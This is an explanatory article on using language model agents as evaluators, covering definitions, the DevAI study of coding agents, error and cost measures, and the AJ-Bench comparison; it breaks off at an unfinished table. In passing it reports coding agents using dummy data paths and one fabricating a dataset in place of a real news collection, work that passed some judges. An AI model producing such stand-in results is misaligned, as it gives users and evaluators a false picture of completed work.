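# Using language model agents to evaluate generated content

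## What an agent evaluator is

An agent evaluator is a language model system that judges a piece of work by running its own checks and basing its verdict on the results. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reading the result and continuing from there. The work being judged, called the item, can be an answer, a report, a program or a trajectory, which is the record of the steps another agent took. Most research papers call this approach agent-as-a-judge. A simpler kind of evaluator, the fixed-context judge, is a language model that bases its verdict only on the material it is given. Developers use both kinds to compare and train models.

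Suppose a market report states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the weight-loss drug Foundayo on 1 May 2026. A fixed-context judge that is given only the report can check whether the sentence is clear and whether the date agrees with other dates in the text. It cannot check whether the date is true, because the sentence would read just as well with the right date. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* gives the date as 1 April. An agent evaluator that opens that list can mark the claim wrong and cite the row that contradicts it.

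### From human graders to agents

Open-ended writing was first graded by people, and researchers still measure other methods against human grades. But human grading is slow and expensive, and graders disagree. Formulas that count shared words offered a cheaper substitute. BLEU, developed at IBM in 2001, scores a machine translation by how closely it matches professional human translations, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Neither is much use on the Foundayo report, where the true sentence and the false one differ by one word. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, notes that such scores often correlate poorly with human judgement on open-ended tasks.

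In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested strong language models as graders of chat answers. Judges such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result made the fixed-context judge a standard tool, although such judges were already known to favor long answers and text that resembles their own. Yu also cites an experiment in which a GPT-4 grader ranked a nonsense response highly when it was presented in the right way.

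One remedy was to use several models. In ChatEval, model instances with different personas argue about an answer before they rate it, and according to Yu this improved correlation with human ratings by roughly 10 to 16% over a single judge. Debate can correct one model's quirks, but it can't supply a fact that none of the models has, such as an approval date. The move to agents came as the items being judged changed from chat answers to software and long chains of actions. The term "agent-as-a-judge" comes from the 2024 DevAI study, in which an agent graded AI-written software.

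### The two definitions

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the contrast into symbols in the survey's November version. The fixed-context judge is a function of two inputs:

$$\hat{y} = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the item and $C$ is the context the developer supplies with it, such as a reference answer, worked examples or a rubric (the full set of criteria the item should meet). $J_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model acting as judge, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two items or a written critique. The verdict can depend only on $x$, $C$ and what the model learned in training.

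For the agent evaluator, the survey describes a loop. The state $s_t$ is what the evaluator has to work with at step $t$. At the start, $s_0$ contains the item and any initial context. From the current state the evaluator chooses its next action, $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the evaluator's way of choosing, and the sign $\sim$ allows for chance in the choice, since language models often give different outputs on different runs. $\Omega$ carries out the action and returns an observation, $o_t$:

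$$o_t = \Omega(a_t)$$

The update $u$ then adds the action and the observation to the state, which gives the evaluator its starting point for the next step:

$$s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

When the evaluation ends, at step $T$, the function $g$ turns the accumulated state into a verdict:

$$\hat{y} = g(s_T)$$

In the Foundayo case, $s_0$ holds the report and an instruction to check its dates. The first action opens the FDA list, and the observation is a row with the drug's name and 1 April 2026. The report gives a different date, so the next state contains a finding, which is the result of a check together with the evidence for it. If nothing else needs checking, $g$ returns a fail. Actions can also run a program, query a database or hand part of the judgement to a sub-agent, which is another model instance inside the evaluator.

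### Two kinds of missing evidence

You et al. distinguish two ways the pair $(x, C)$ can be insufficient. In the first, the verdict depends on the state of the world, such as files, database records, the result of running some code, or the current content of a web page. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

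*SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) gives a messier example. A user asks for a booking in Oxford, but the agent confirms Cambridge in fluent, friendly prose and never records how many people are coming. A careful reader of the conversation could catch the wrong city, since both names appear there, but would have to check the booking record to see that the party size is missing.

The other shortfall is gaps in the model's knowledge. A judge's knowledge is limited to its training data, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) points out that it may be thin on recent events, rare names and specialised fields. The paper stresses that the judge gives no sign when these gaps lead it to a wrong verdict. It may accept a plausible invention, or reject a sound new method because the method is missing from its training data.

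A stronger model does not remove the difficulty, because a judge cannot recover from its input a distinction that the input does not contain. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. A judge read this answer three times without the passages and found no error each time. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. Background knowledge can sometimes fill the gap, but Kumar and colleagues found it partial and unreliable.

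Their remedy was to put the passages in the prompt, so the judge still had a fixed context. That works when the developer knows beforehand what information the judge will need and already has it. An agent evaluator is for cases where someone would otherwise have to look for that information.

However, an evaluator could open the right FDA page and still grade from memory. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested judges told to grade answers against a supplied reference, and swapped in references that conflicted with what the models had learned in training. The judges often failed to follow these references.

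### Where the boundary runs

The word "agent" is used loosely. You et al. set three conditions for an agent evaluator. The procedure must exist to reach a verdict on a specified item. It must contain at least one real check, meaning an operation that obtains evidence, tests a particular claim or constraint, or reconsiders a judgement in light of another check's findings. A later step must use the result. Having several models does not by itself make a system an agent evaluator.

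Scoring the Foundayo report with five copies of one prompt and taking a majority vote is not agent evaluation, because it only repeats a single overall judgement and counts the answers. Giving the copies different personas (a doctor, an investor, an editor) doesn't change this if each still scores the whole report independently. Step-by-step reasoning inside one model call doesn't qualify either, nor does a plan of checks that nobody carries out.

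A system that runs the same web search for every item qualifies as an agent evaluator if it uses the search result to reach its verdict. A system also qualifies if five verifiers each test a different claim and pass their findings to a final step. The evidence doesn't have to change the verdict every time, and the FDA page will often confirm the date.

The definition of agent evaluation includes a fixed round of criticism, in which one model reads another's reasoning and then revises its own score, even if neither model consults anything outside the prompt. Such an exchange may catch a reasoning error, but it doesn't supply either kind of missing evidence. A system can therefore meet the definition without being able to check a date.

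### Who chooses the next check

Agent evaluators also differ in how much they decide for themselves. In the simplest designs, the developer fixes the checks in advance. For example, the evaluator extracts each approval date from a report, looks it up, and compares the two. This routine is easy to repeat and treats all reports alike, but it would miss a false claim about a drug's price.

Other evaluators read the item before planning their checks. Given a report, they list its claims and then check each one. DREAM (You et al.), a system for grading research reports, writes fact checks and validation questions for each case before carrying out any of them.

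An evaluator can also change its checks as it finds new information. A note under the FDA list says that its descriptions of approved uses are for presentation only and refers readers to the prescribing information. An evaluator that opened the list to check a date could notice the note, then open the drug's label to check the report's claims about who may take it. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) goes much further by placing the judge in a simulated world as a character alongside the agent under test. The judge devises probes to elicit the behaviour it is assessing, with up to 50 tool steps for each move. It ends the episode once it has relevant evidence and a verdict consistent with that evidence. If the simulation runs out of time first, a scorer uses whatever evidence has accumulated.

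An evaluator can revise its checks while following a fixed rule, as in the method of Badshah and colleagues. The judge first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If it is still too unsure, it abstains and flags the item for a person. The developer wrote every branch beforehand, but the result of each step determines whether the next one happens, which is enough to count as revision by the survey's criteria. A plan tailored to the item does not count if the evaluator follows it to the end regardless of what it finds.

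One system can combine all three kinds of control. Khoury and colleagues' software converts each turn of a conversation into a list of small criteria, tries to resolve them with fixed rules and small language-processing models, and, in its fuller version, sends some of the unresolved ones to a large language model. The January 2026 version of *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by You, Cai and colleagues, arranged judges in a progression from "procedural" through "reactive" to "self-evolving", the last of which rewrite their own rubrics and memory. The November version treats control as a design choice, which seems more accurate because a fixed routine isn't primitive if every report needs the same three facts checked.

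### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator of any design can make the mistake of passing a bad item or failing a good one. To count these errors, researchers need reference labels, which are the answers they treat as correct for the test. For example, in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model judge graded GPT-4o's answers. Two of the paper's authors also graded them, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Rounded to whole answers per hundred, the results were as follows.

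| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 61 | 1 | 62 |
| Judge: fail | 11 | 27 | 38 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells. Precision, recall and F1 depend on what the evaluator is trying to detect, which here is bad answers.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of all items on which judge and reference label match | (61 + 27) / 100 = 88% |
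| False pass rate | Share of bad items that the judge accepts | 1 / 28 = 3.6% |
| False fail rate | Share of good items that the judge rejects | 11 / 72 = 15.3% |
| Precision | Share of the judge's rejections that are right | 27 / 38 = 71.1% |
| Recall | Share of bad items that the judge catches | 27 / 28 = 96.4% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low | 2 × 27 / (2 × 27 + 11 + 1) = 81.8% |

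The judge is strict, which the 88% agreement figure alone does not show. It accepts almost no bad answers but rejects about one good answer in seven. *Beyond Case Law* attributes these rejections partly to answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified, which the model marked wrong and a person would accept.

Agreement can also be high for a useless judge. On the same hundred answers, a program that passed everything would score 72% agreement, with a false pass rate of 100%. A published F1 means little unless the reader knows which class was the target. The same judge's F1 rises from 82% to 91% if the target is good answers instead of bad ones.

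Precision also depends on the share of bad answers in the collection. Suppose this judge had the same two error rates on a collection where only 5 answers in 100 were bad. It would catch nearly all 5 but wrongly reject 14 or 15 good ones, so only about a quarter of its rejections would be right.

Some studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items an evaluator catches and the share of good items it passes. The legal judge scores about 0.91, and the program that passes everything scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a collection of claims with known labels. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

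## How one agent evaluator judged software against 365 requirements

The 2024 DevAI study is a good first example because the researchers published the criteria, the evaluator's parts and the costs. For *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who worked at Meta and at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, built the DevAI collection of programming tasks and had three coding agents attempt them. A panel of people, a fixed-context judge and an agent evaluator then graded the same results. A later version (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, adds an analysis of the evaluator's mistakes and a check by outsiders.

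### The tasks and the coding agents

DevAI has 55 tasks. Each is a small AI project that a research engineer might be given, such as building a program that recognises emotion in speech. Each task begins with a request in plain English and includes a list of requirements that serves as the rubric. The tasks have 365 requirements in total.

The researchers wrote every requirement as a yes-or-no question and moved anything vaguer to a separate list of 125 optional preferences. In a task about repainting a photograph in the style of a famous picture, saving the processing time to a named file is a requirement, while making the result visually appealing is a preference. The agreement figures cover only the requirements, so they come from questions designed to be easy to judge. They are also weak evidence of how well the software works, because a speech program that is usually wrong can still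 meet the requirement to save its accuracy to a file.

Requirements can depend on one another. For example, a chart of results means little if the program never loaded the data. Zhuge and colleagues therefore report two pass rates. For the first, they judge each requirement alone. For the second, they count a requirement as met only if everything it depends on is met too.

The three coding agents were MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands. All were open-source and ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. OpenHands averaged 6 minutes and 6.38 USD per task, while GPT-Pilot averaged 27 minutes. MetaGPT was the cheapest at 1.19 USD, but it saved no code file on most tasks.

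The human panel judged that GPT-Pilot met 45% of the requirements, OpenHands 43% and MetaGPT 22%. With dependencies counted, the figures fall to 29%, 29% and 7%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one task out of 55, and MetaGPT completed none.

### Following task 51

Task 51 asks for images with hidden text. The coding agent has to follow a blog post called *Hidden in Plain Sight*, write a script in `src/visualize.py`, and save 1080p images in the folder `results/`. Some images must conceal the word "FUTURE", and the agent should verify by hand that the text is there. DevAI turns this into three requirements:

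- **R0:** set up the script in `src/visualize.py` according to the blog post.
- **R1:** produce images at 1080p and save them in `results/`. This depends on R0.
- **R2:** create images that embed "FUTURE" and save them in `results/`. This depends on R1.

No requirement covers the instruction to verify the images, so a coding agent that skips this step loses nothing.

The evaluator first maps the workspace, the folder of files the coding agent left behind. It then takes one requirement at a time. For R0, the locate module gives the language model the map and the text of the requirement, and the model returns a list of at most five relevant file paths, which should include `src/visualize.py`. The read module opens the files; it handles 33 formats, including images, which matters for R1 and R2. If a trajectory is available, the retrieve module extracts the latest steps in which the coding agent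 ran, loaded or saved those files, along with any error messages. Finally, the ask module gives the model the requirement and the collected evidence, and the model returns "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short justification.

The 2025 version illustrates this with two attempts at a shortened form of the task. One coding agent could not open the blog post and ran out of time. Its script contained a function that returned nothing, and the evaluator gave it 0 out of 2. The other agent wrote a script that called an image generator. It produced the files in about 8 minutes and scored 2 out of 2.

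None of the evaluator's modules runs the submitted program, so the evaluator can detect a crash only if the coding agent ran the script and the trajectory records the crash.

### Eight planned modules, five kept

To find out which of the original design's eight modules helped, Zhuge and colleagues ran an ablation, adding the modules one at a time and measuring how often the evaluator's verdicts on OpenHands matched the panel's. The published percentages fit a total of 366 judgements, one more than the stated 365, so the last column converts them to counts out of 366.

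| Module, in order of addition | What it does | Agreement | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Decides whether the requirement is met | 65.03% | 238 |
| Graph | Maps files, modules and their dependencies | 75.95% | 278 |
| Read | Opens the contents of files | 82.24% | 301 |
| Locate | Picks the files a requirement refers to | 90.44% | 331 |
| Search (then removed) | Finds similar snippets of code | 86.06% | 315 |
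| Retrieve | Extracts relevant steps from the trajectory | 90.16% | 330 |
| Planning | Chooses the next actions | 88.52% | 324 |
| Memory | Stores earlier verdicts for later use | 87.97% | 322 |

Most of the improvement came from showing the model the right files. Locate alone added 30 matching verdicts, although it only narrows down what the model reads. Search also narrows the material, but it made the results worse. It returned the three snippets that best matched the requirement, and the workspaces held only a few hundred lines of code, so there was little to gain from leaving most of the code out. Two other search methods did no better than 87.70%. Zhuge and colleagues expect search to become useful in larger projects.

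Adding Retrieve reduced agreement by one verdict on OpenHands but raised it from 83.88% to 86.61% on GPT-Pilot. When the evaluator shortened long trajectories, cutting the beginning kept agreement at 86.61%, while cutting the end lowered it to 82.51%, because the last steps show the state in which the coding agent left the project.

The researchers dropped memory because one wrong verdict could lead to others. For example, if the evaluator wrongly accepted R0 in task 51 and kept that verdict in memory, it would be more likely to accept R1 and R2 as well, even if the images were missing. They dropped planning because unstable plans could make the evidence from different actions inconsistent. The remaining evaluator is close to a fixed routine that treats every requirement the same way.

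The evidence against these two modules is weaker than the explanations suggest. Adding planning reduced the number of verdicts that matched the panel's by six out of 366, and adding memory reduced it by two more. The paper gives one figure for each configuration, so some of the drop could be chance, and the explanations are the researchers' hypotheses. They also chose the modules using the panel's verdicts on OpenHands and then reported agreement on those same verdicts, which probably makes the final figure for OpenHands slightly too high.

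Changing the evaluator's underlying model affected agreement less than adding the useful modules did. In the 2025 version, agreement ranged from 87.76% with Llama 3.2 to 92.95% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main experiments used GPT-4o, which also powered the coding agents. Agreement was higher with Claude, which suggests that the evaluator did not need to share a model with the systems it judged.

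### Agreement with the human panel

Zhuge and colleagues tested the evaluator and the fixed-context judge in two settings. Each judge had only the finished workspace in the "black-box" setting, and also had the trajectory in the "gray-box" setting. The reference labels were the panel's consensus. The last row of the table is the score a program would get by rejecting every requirement, calculated from the panel's pass rates.

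| Agreement with the consensus | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context judge, workspace only | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| Agent evaluator, workspace only | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
| Fixed-context judge, with trajectory | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Agent evaluator, with trajectory | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Human evaluator 38bb | 92.63% | 90.98% | 89.89% |
| Human evaluator 231a | 92.07% | 87.43% | 89.07% |
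| Human evaluator cn9o | 83.33% | 76.23% | 78.15% |
| Majority vote of the three | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |
| Rejecting everything | 77.87% | 55.20% | 57.11% |

(The paper's text credits the agent evaluator with 92.07% on OpenHands, but in its results table that figure belongs to MetaGPT.)

The agent evaluator beat the fixed-context judge in all six comparisons. With trajectories, it averaged 89.6% across the three coding agents, while the fixed-context judge averaged 70.5%. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark built to test agent evaluators, also found that they outperformed fixed-context judges.

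Trajectories helped the agent evaluator on two of the three systems. On MetaGPT, they lowered the fixed-context judge's agreement by 15 points, although Zhuge and colleagues describe both judges as doing better with them. Extra material seems to be of little use to a judge that cannot pick out the relevant part. The researchers collected the trajectories by hand and describe such data as nearly impossible to get in practice. The workspace-only rows are therefore the realistic ones for anyone judging a closed commercial product.

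In that setting the evaluator overrated GPT-Pilot. It passed 53% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, compared with the panel's 45%, while its pass rate for OpenHands was almost exactly right. With dependencies counted, the evaluator scored GPT-Pilot at 40% and OpenHands at 26%, while the panel scored both at 29%. A developer relying on the evaluator would have wrongly preferred GPT-Pilot. One of the human evaluators noted that GPT-Pilot often used dummy data paths, which may look fine to a judge that only reads files. Giving the evaluator the trajectories removed most of the error.

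Verdicts on whole tasks were even less reliable, because one wrong verdict on a requirement can turn a failed task into a completed one. The evaluator credited GPT-Pilot with three completed tasks in both settings, but the panel found one.

### Most requirements were unmet

A strict judge can score well on DevAI because few requirements were met. On MetaGPT's output, rejecting every requirement would match the panel 78% of the time, only slightly less than the fixed-context judge's 84%. Zhuge and colleagues warn about this problem and add precision-recall curves.

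The published figures for OpenHands are enough to work out the rates of false fails and false passes. The panel passed 157 requirements and failed 209. The fixed-context judge, with the workspace only, passed 42 and disagreed with the panel 145 times. Because it passed 115 fewer than the panel, it must have made 115 more false fails than false passes. The two add up to 145, so there were 130 false fails and 15 false passes. The same calculation works for the other rows.

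| Judge on OpenHands | False fails (of 157 met) | False passes (of 209 unmet) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context, workspace only | 130 (83%) | 15 (7%) | 0.55 |
| Agent, workspace only | 18 (11%) | 17 (8%) | 0.90 |
| Fixed-context, with trajectory | 53 (34%) | 54 (26%) | 0.70 |
| Agent, with trajectory | 17 (11%) | 19 (9%) | 0.90 |

When given only the workspace, the fixed-context judge did little better than a program that rejects everything, which would score 0.5. The agent evaluator recognised almost nine in ten of the requirements that OpenHands had met, so its score did not come from simply being strict. But it accepted about as much bad work as the fixed-context judge did in that setting. Its whole advantage there was that it accepted more of the good work, so someone worried mainly about accepting faulty software would have gained nothing by switching to it.

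The 2025 version sorts 36 of the evaluator's wrong verdicts by type, and half concern datasets or data processing. One speech recognition task required tuning settings such as the learning rate. The evaluator passed the script because it set these values, but people noticed that it never adjusted them. In another task, OpenHands had made up a dataset in place of a well-known collection of news articles. According to the text, the evaluator checked the file's path and contents and mistook it for the real collection, but the accompanying table lists the verdicts the other way round.

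### "As reliable as" people

Zhuge and colleagues conclude that their evaluator "is as reliable as our human evaluation baseline". Three of the paper's authors, all experienced in AI, provided that baseline. They first judged the software separately, with deliberately minimal instructions, and pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. They then argued over their differences until they agreed, and used the consensus as the reference label.

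Each person's score measures agreement with an answer key they helped write, which favours the people. The researchers trusted any answer that all three had agreed on from the start. If all three made the same mistake, it would become part of the key, so they would be marked correct and an evaluator that judged the requirement correctly would be marked wrong.

The comparison also favours the machine because the three people had no common instructions and applied different standards. 38bb wrote that the code had to execute, while cn9o read the requirements literally and judged by eye, without running anything. Some of the human error reported in the table is therefore disagreement about what a requirement meant, which a page of shared guidance might have settled.

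The claim also depends heavily on one person, cn9o. Averaged over the three coding agents, the evaluator with trajectories reached 89.6%, compared with 91.2% for 38bb, 89.5% for 231a and 79.2% for cn9o. It beat the average of the three people because cn9o scored far below the other two. Their majority vote scored higher than the evaluator, at 94.4%, though that figure is raised by the fact that the same three people wrote the answer key.

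For the 2025 version, the researchers recruited ten master's and doctoral students with no connection to the project. The students judged OpenHands' work on 7 tasks, which had 42 requirements in total, and their majority vote matched the three authors' consensus on 40. This is decent evidence that the consensus was not peculiar to those authors, but the sample is small and it tests the consensus rather than the evaluator. Overall, on requirements with clear answers, the evaluator agreed with the consensus about as often as one careful author did before discussion.

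### Time and money

| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1,297.50 USD | 86.5 hours |
| Agent evaluator | 30.58 USD | 118.43 minutes |
| Fixed-context judge | 29.63 USD | 10.99 minutes |

The agent evaluator cost under a dollar more than the fixed-context judge but took almost eleven times as long. The costs were close because the fixed-context judge had no modules to select its material, so it processed far more text for each verdict. Both costs include only the fees for using the models, not the work of designing the evaluator and collecting the trajectories.

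The evaluator cost 2.36% as much as the panel and took 2.28% as much time. The paper's cost section swaps the two, giving 2.29% for cost and 2.36% for time, and the 2025 version repeats the error. The error also appears in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the wider field, which gives 2.29% for cost.

The wage matters far more than the swap. Zhuge and colleagues calculate the human cost at 15 USD an hour, which they call a minimum wage and assume is enough to hire an AI expert. It is enough to hire a student, since the ten outside evaluators received an average of 15.20 USD for a little over an hour's work. Experts usually cost more. The freelancers who solved machine learning tasks for *SUPER* (2024), another benchmark, earned 30 to 40 USD an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Information Research Scientists* reports median US pay of 67.74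 USD an hour for that occupation in May 2024. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) cites about 100 USD an hour for specialists who wrote and checked graduate-level science questions.

| Hourly rate | Cost of 86.5 hours | Agent evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 15 USD (the paper's assumption) | 1,297.50 USD | 2.36% |
| 30 to 40 USD (freelancers) | 2,595 to 3,460 USD | 1.18% to 0.88% |
| 67.74 USD (US median for researchers) | 5,860 USD | 0.52% |
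| 100 USD (scientific specialists) | 8,650 USD | 0.35% |

An employer also pays for benefits. *AlphaEval* (2026), which prices the human labour that AI agents might replace, multiplies US wages by 1.3 to cover them. Applying the same multiplier here would raise the median figure to about 7,600 USD.

However, the 86.5 hours cover three people's work and their debate, which produced better judgments than the evaluator did. The evaluator performed about as well as one person working alone, who needed 16.5 to 22 hours. At the median wage, the average of about 19 hours costs about 1,310 USD, almost exactly the paper's original figure. So 2.3% is a reasonable estimate of the evaluator's cost relative to a single expert's.

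## Deciding whether a judgement needs an agent

An agent evaluator takes longer than a simpler judge and has more steps that can go wrong, so a developer should first find out whether something simpler would do. Three questions are enough for most cases:

1. Can a program settle the matter? If so, use a script.
2. If not, does the supplied text contain all the decisive evidence, or can the developer add what is missing? If so, use a fixed-context judge.
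3. If not, can tools reach the missing evidence? If they can, use an agent evaluator. If they can't, ask a person.

The answers can differ between criteria for the same item. For the market report on Foundayo, they might come out like this:

| Criterion | Judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report has at most 2,000 words | Script | A program can count them |
| The summary agrees with the body | Fixed-context judge | Both are in the report |
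| The claims about rival drugs are true | Agent evaluator | The claims vary from report to report, and the evidence is on the web |
| The sales forecast is sensible | Person | No source settles it, and experts may weigh the risks differently |

### What speaks for each kind of judge

Anthropic advises developers to use scripts wherever possible, because they are fast, cheap and easy to debug, and give the same result every time. A script can also check information outside the text, for example by querying the airline's database in the flight-booking case.

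However, scripts can reject good work that comes in an unexpected form. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some tasks were also ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a less restrictive set-up for the model.

A fixed-context judge handles varied wording better, and it suits criteria such as clarity, tone and consistency. However, it is hard to know whether the supplied evidence is complete. In *NEIGHBOR* (2026), a study of an assistant for community services, an expert and a model judge graded the same 350 answers from seven versions of the system, using the same reference answers. The expert accepted extra details if they did not contradict the reference. The judge was instructed to treat any detail missing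 from the reference as fabricated, so it scored the four versions that used tools 1 to 2 points lower than the expert did. The judge and the expert would have picked different versions as the best. A better rule about extra details would probably have closed much of the gap without an agent, but someone would still have to look up the details to know whether they were true.

An agent evaluator is most useful when the evidence exists but its location changes from item to item, so nobody can write the lookup in advance. People are still needed when the agent can't access the evidence, such as a company's confidential sales figures, or when experts disagree about what counts as good. Anthropic gives the example that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, which more searching will not settle. Anthropic also suggests letting a model judge answer "Unknown" when it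 lacks information, and a developer can then send those items to a person.

### The same models with and without tools

*AJ-Bench*, published in April 2026, tests what tools add to a language model judge by running the same model with and without them. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories in three domains. The search tasks ask for facts from the web, the data tasks involve files or a database, and the office tasks involve editing presentations, documents and spreadsheets. For the data and office tasks, the researchers replay the agent's recorded actions so the judge can inspect the resulting state.

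The main comparison covers 13 fixed-context judges. Two of them, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on a low reasoning setting and the open model deepseek-v3.2, were also run as agents. The scores below are F1 for identifying good trajectories, averaged over three runs. In the search tasks, F1 is calculated over single facts or rubric items instead of whole trajectories. The third column shows the score of a judge that passes everything.

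| Subset | Trajectories | Pass everything | gpt-5-mini, without → with tools | deepseek-v3.2, without → with tools | gemini-3-pro, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 64.1 | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep search | 156 | 79.6 | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Files | 129 | 62.0 | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 | 75.7 |
| Database | 100 | 63.9 | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 | 73.2 |
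| Presentations | 42 | 66.7 | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 | 76.1 |
| Documents | 24 | 66.7 | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 38 | 66.7 | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Average of subsets | | 67.1 | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 | 75.1 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for both models and helped in every subset. For gpt-5-mini, the three largest gains were in office software. For deepseek-v3.2, the largest gain was in presentations, followed by deep search.

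The office gains probably reflect how little information the fixed-context judge had. Its prompt contains the instruction and the trajectory, and the published example of an office trajectory is a list of clicks and drags with screen coordinates. The task in that example was to move a picture to the right side of slide 2. The log records a left-to-right drag, but not whether the mouse had grabbed the picture. The agent evaluator clicked on the picture in the live presentation and read its position, which was right of centre.

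The figures for the small subsets are rough. The document subset has 24 trajectories, so a single verdict is about 4% of the total, and the 95% confidence intervals for deepseek-v3.2 with and without tools overlap almost completely. For deep search, the largest subset, the two intervals do not overlap for either model.

The reference labels also differ in quality. In wide search, six language models chose the labels by majority vote, so that score partly measures agreement with other models. In the data tasks, the labels came from scripts that inspect the final state, followed by a manual check. Anyone who has such a script can answer yes to the first of the three questions and doesn't need an agent. The reason to use an agent there is that every new task otherwise needs a new script.

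### Passing everything scores 67

A judge that passes everything catches all the good items, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of items that are good, $p$. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A judge that passes everything would score 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.667 on the office subsets, where half the trajectories are good. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file trajectories and about 66% of the deep search items are good, so this judge would score 0.620 on the file subset and 0.796 on deep search. Its average over the seven subsets is 0.671, higher than 9 of the 13 fixed-context judges, including gpt-5-mini and deepseek-v3.2 without tools. On deep search it also scores higher than gpt-5-mini with tools.

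F1 therefore makes the agents look closer to a useless judge than they are. Balanced accuracy, on which passing everything scores 50%, is a fairer measure. The published error rates give these averages over the seven subsets:

| Judge | False pass rate | False fail rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, without tools | 37% | 42% | 61% |
| gpt-5-mini, with tools | 26% | 29% | 73% |
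| deepseek-v3.2, without tools | 38% | 33% | 65% |
| deepseek-v3.2, with tools | 34% | 15% | 75% |

Tools still help when the measure changes, but they help each model differently. With tools, gpt-5-mini accepted less bad work and rejected less good work, while deepseek-v3.2 improved mostly by accepting more good work. Even with tools, deepseek-v3.2 accepted 57% of the bad database trajectories, and its false pass rate in deep search rose from 21% to 36%. A developer who mainly wants to keep out bad work might prefer gpt-5-mini, despite its lower F1.

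### Does an agent beat the best fixed-context judge?

*AJ-Bench* states that its agents consistently outperform the best existing fixed-context judges, but its results contradict this for one of the two agents. Google's gemini-3-pro scored 75.1 without tools, while gpt-5-mini scored 72.4 with tools. Gemini was ahead in all four search and data subsets, about level in presentations and documents, and behind only in spreadsheets. The other agent, deepseek-v3.2, beat Gemini by 2.3 points on average.

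A stronger model can evidently infer a lot from the same log. Without tools, gemini-3-pro scored 76.1 on presentations, compared with 45.1 for gpt-5-mini. But tools can help strong models too. In tests of four more models on three of the subsets, tools raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The smaller gemini-3-flash went from 78.3 to 90.5 on presentations. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

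The agent's design also matters. The researchers rebuilt it with ReAct, a common framework in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. With this version, gpt-5-mini scored 51.1 in wide search, almost 10 points lower than with no tools.

More reasoning did not reliably help. For gpt-5-mini with tools, the average F1 was 72.4 on the low reasoning setting, 76.0 on medium and 73.8 on high. For deepseek-v3.2, it was 77.3 without extended reasoning and 77.1 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. By contrast, raising the limit on the number of turns deepseek-v3.2 could take increased F1 in every subset tested. The first few extra turns brought the largest gains, and presentations and documents benefited most.

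Forgetting to use a tool was a minor problem in most subsets. In the file tasks, it caused about 5% of deepseek-v3.2's errors, while misreading a tool's output caused 56% and drawing the wrong conclusion from the right evidence caused 37%. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The evaluator found those copies and recognised that a strict reading of the task would fail the agent, but called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and passed it.

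### Choosing between two answers

The results look much less favourable in the comparison that You and colleagues published in November 2026. It covers three benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing scores about 50%. RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning; RM-Bench has subtle errors in answers of varying style; and JudgeBench has questions with objectively correct answers.

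| Method | Kind | Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
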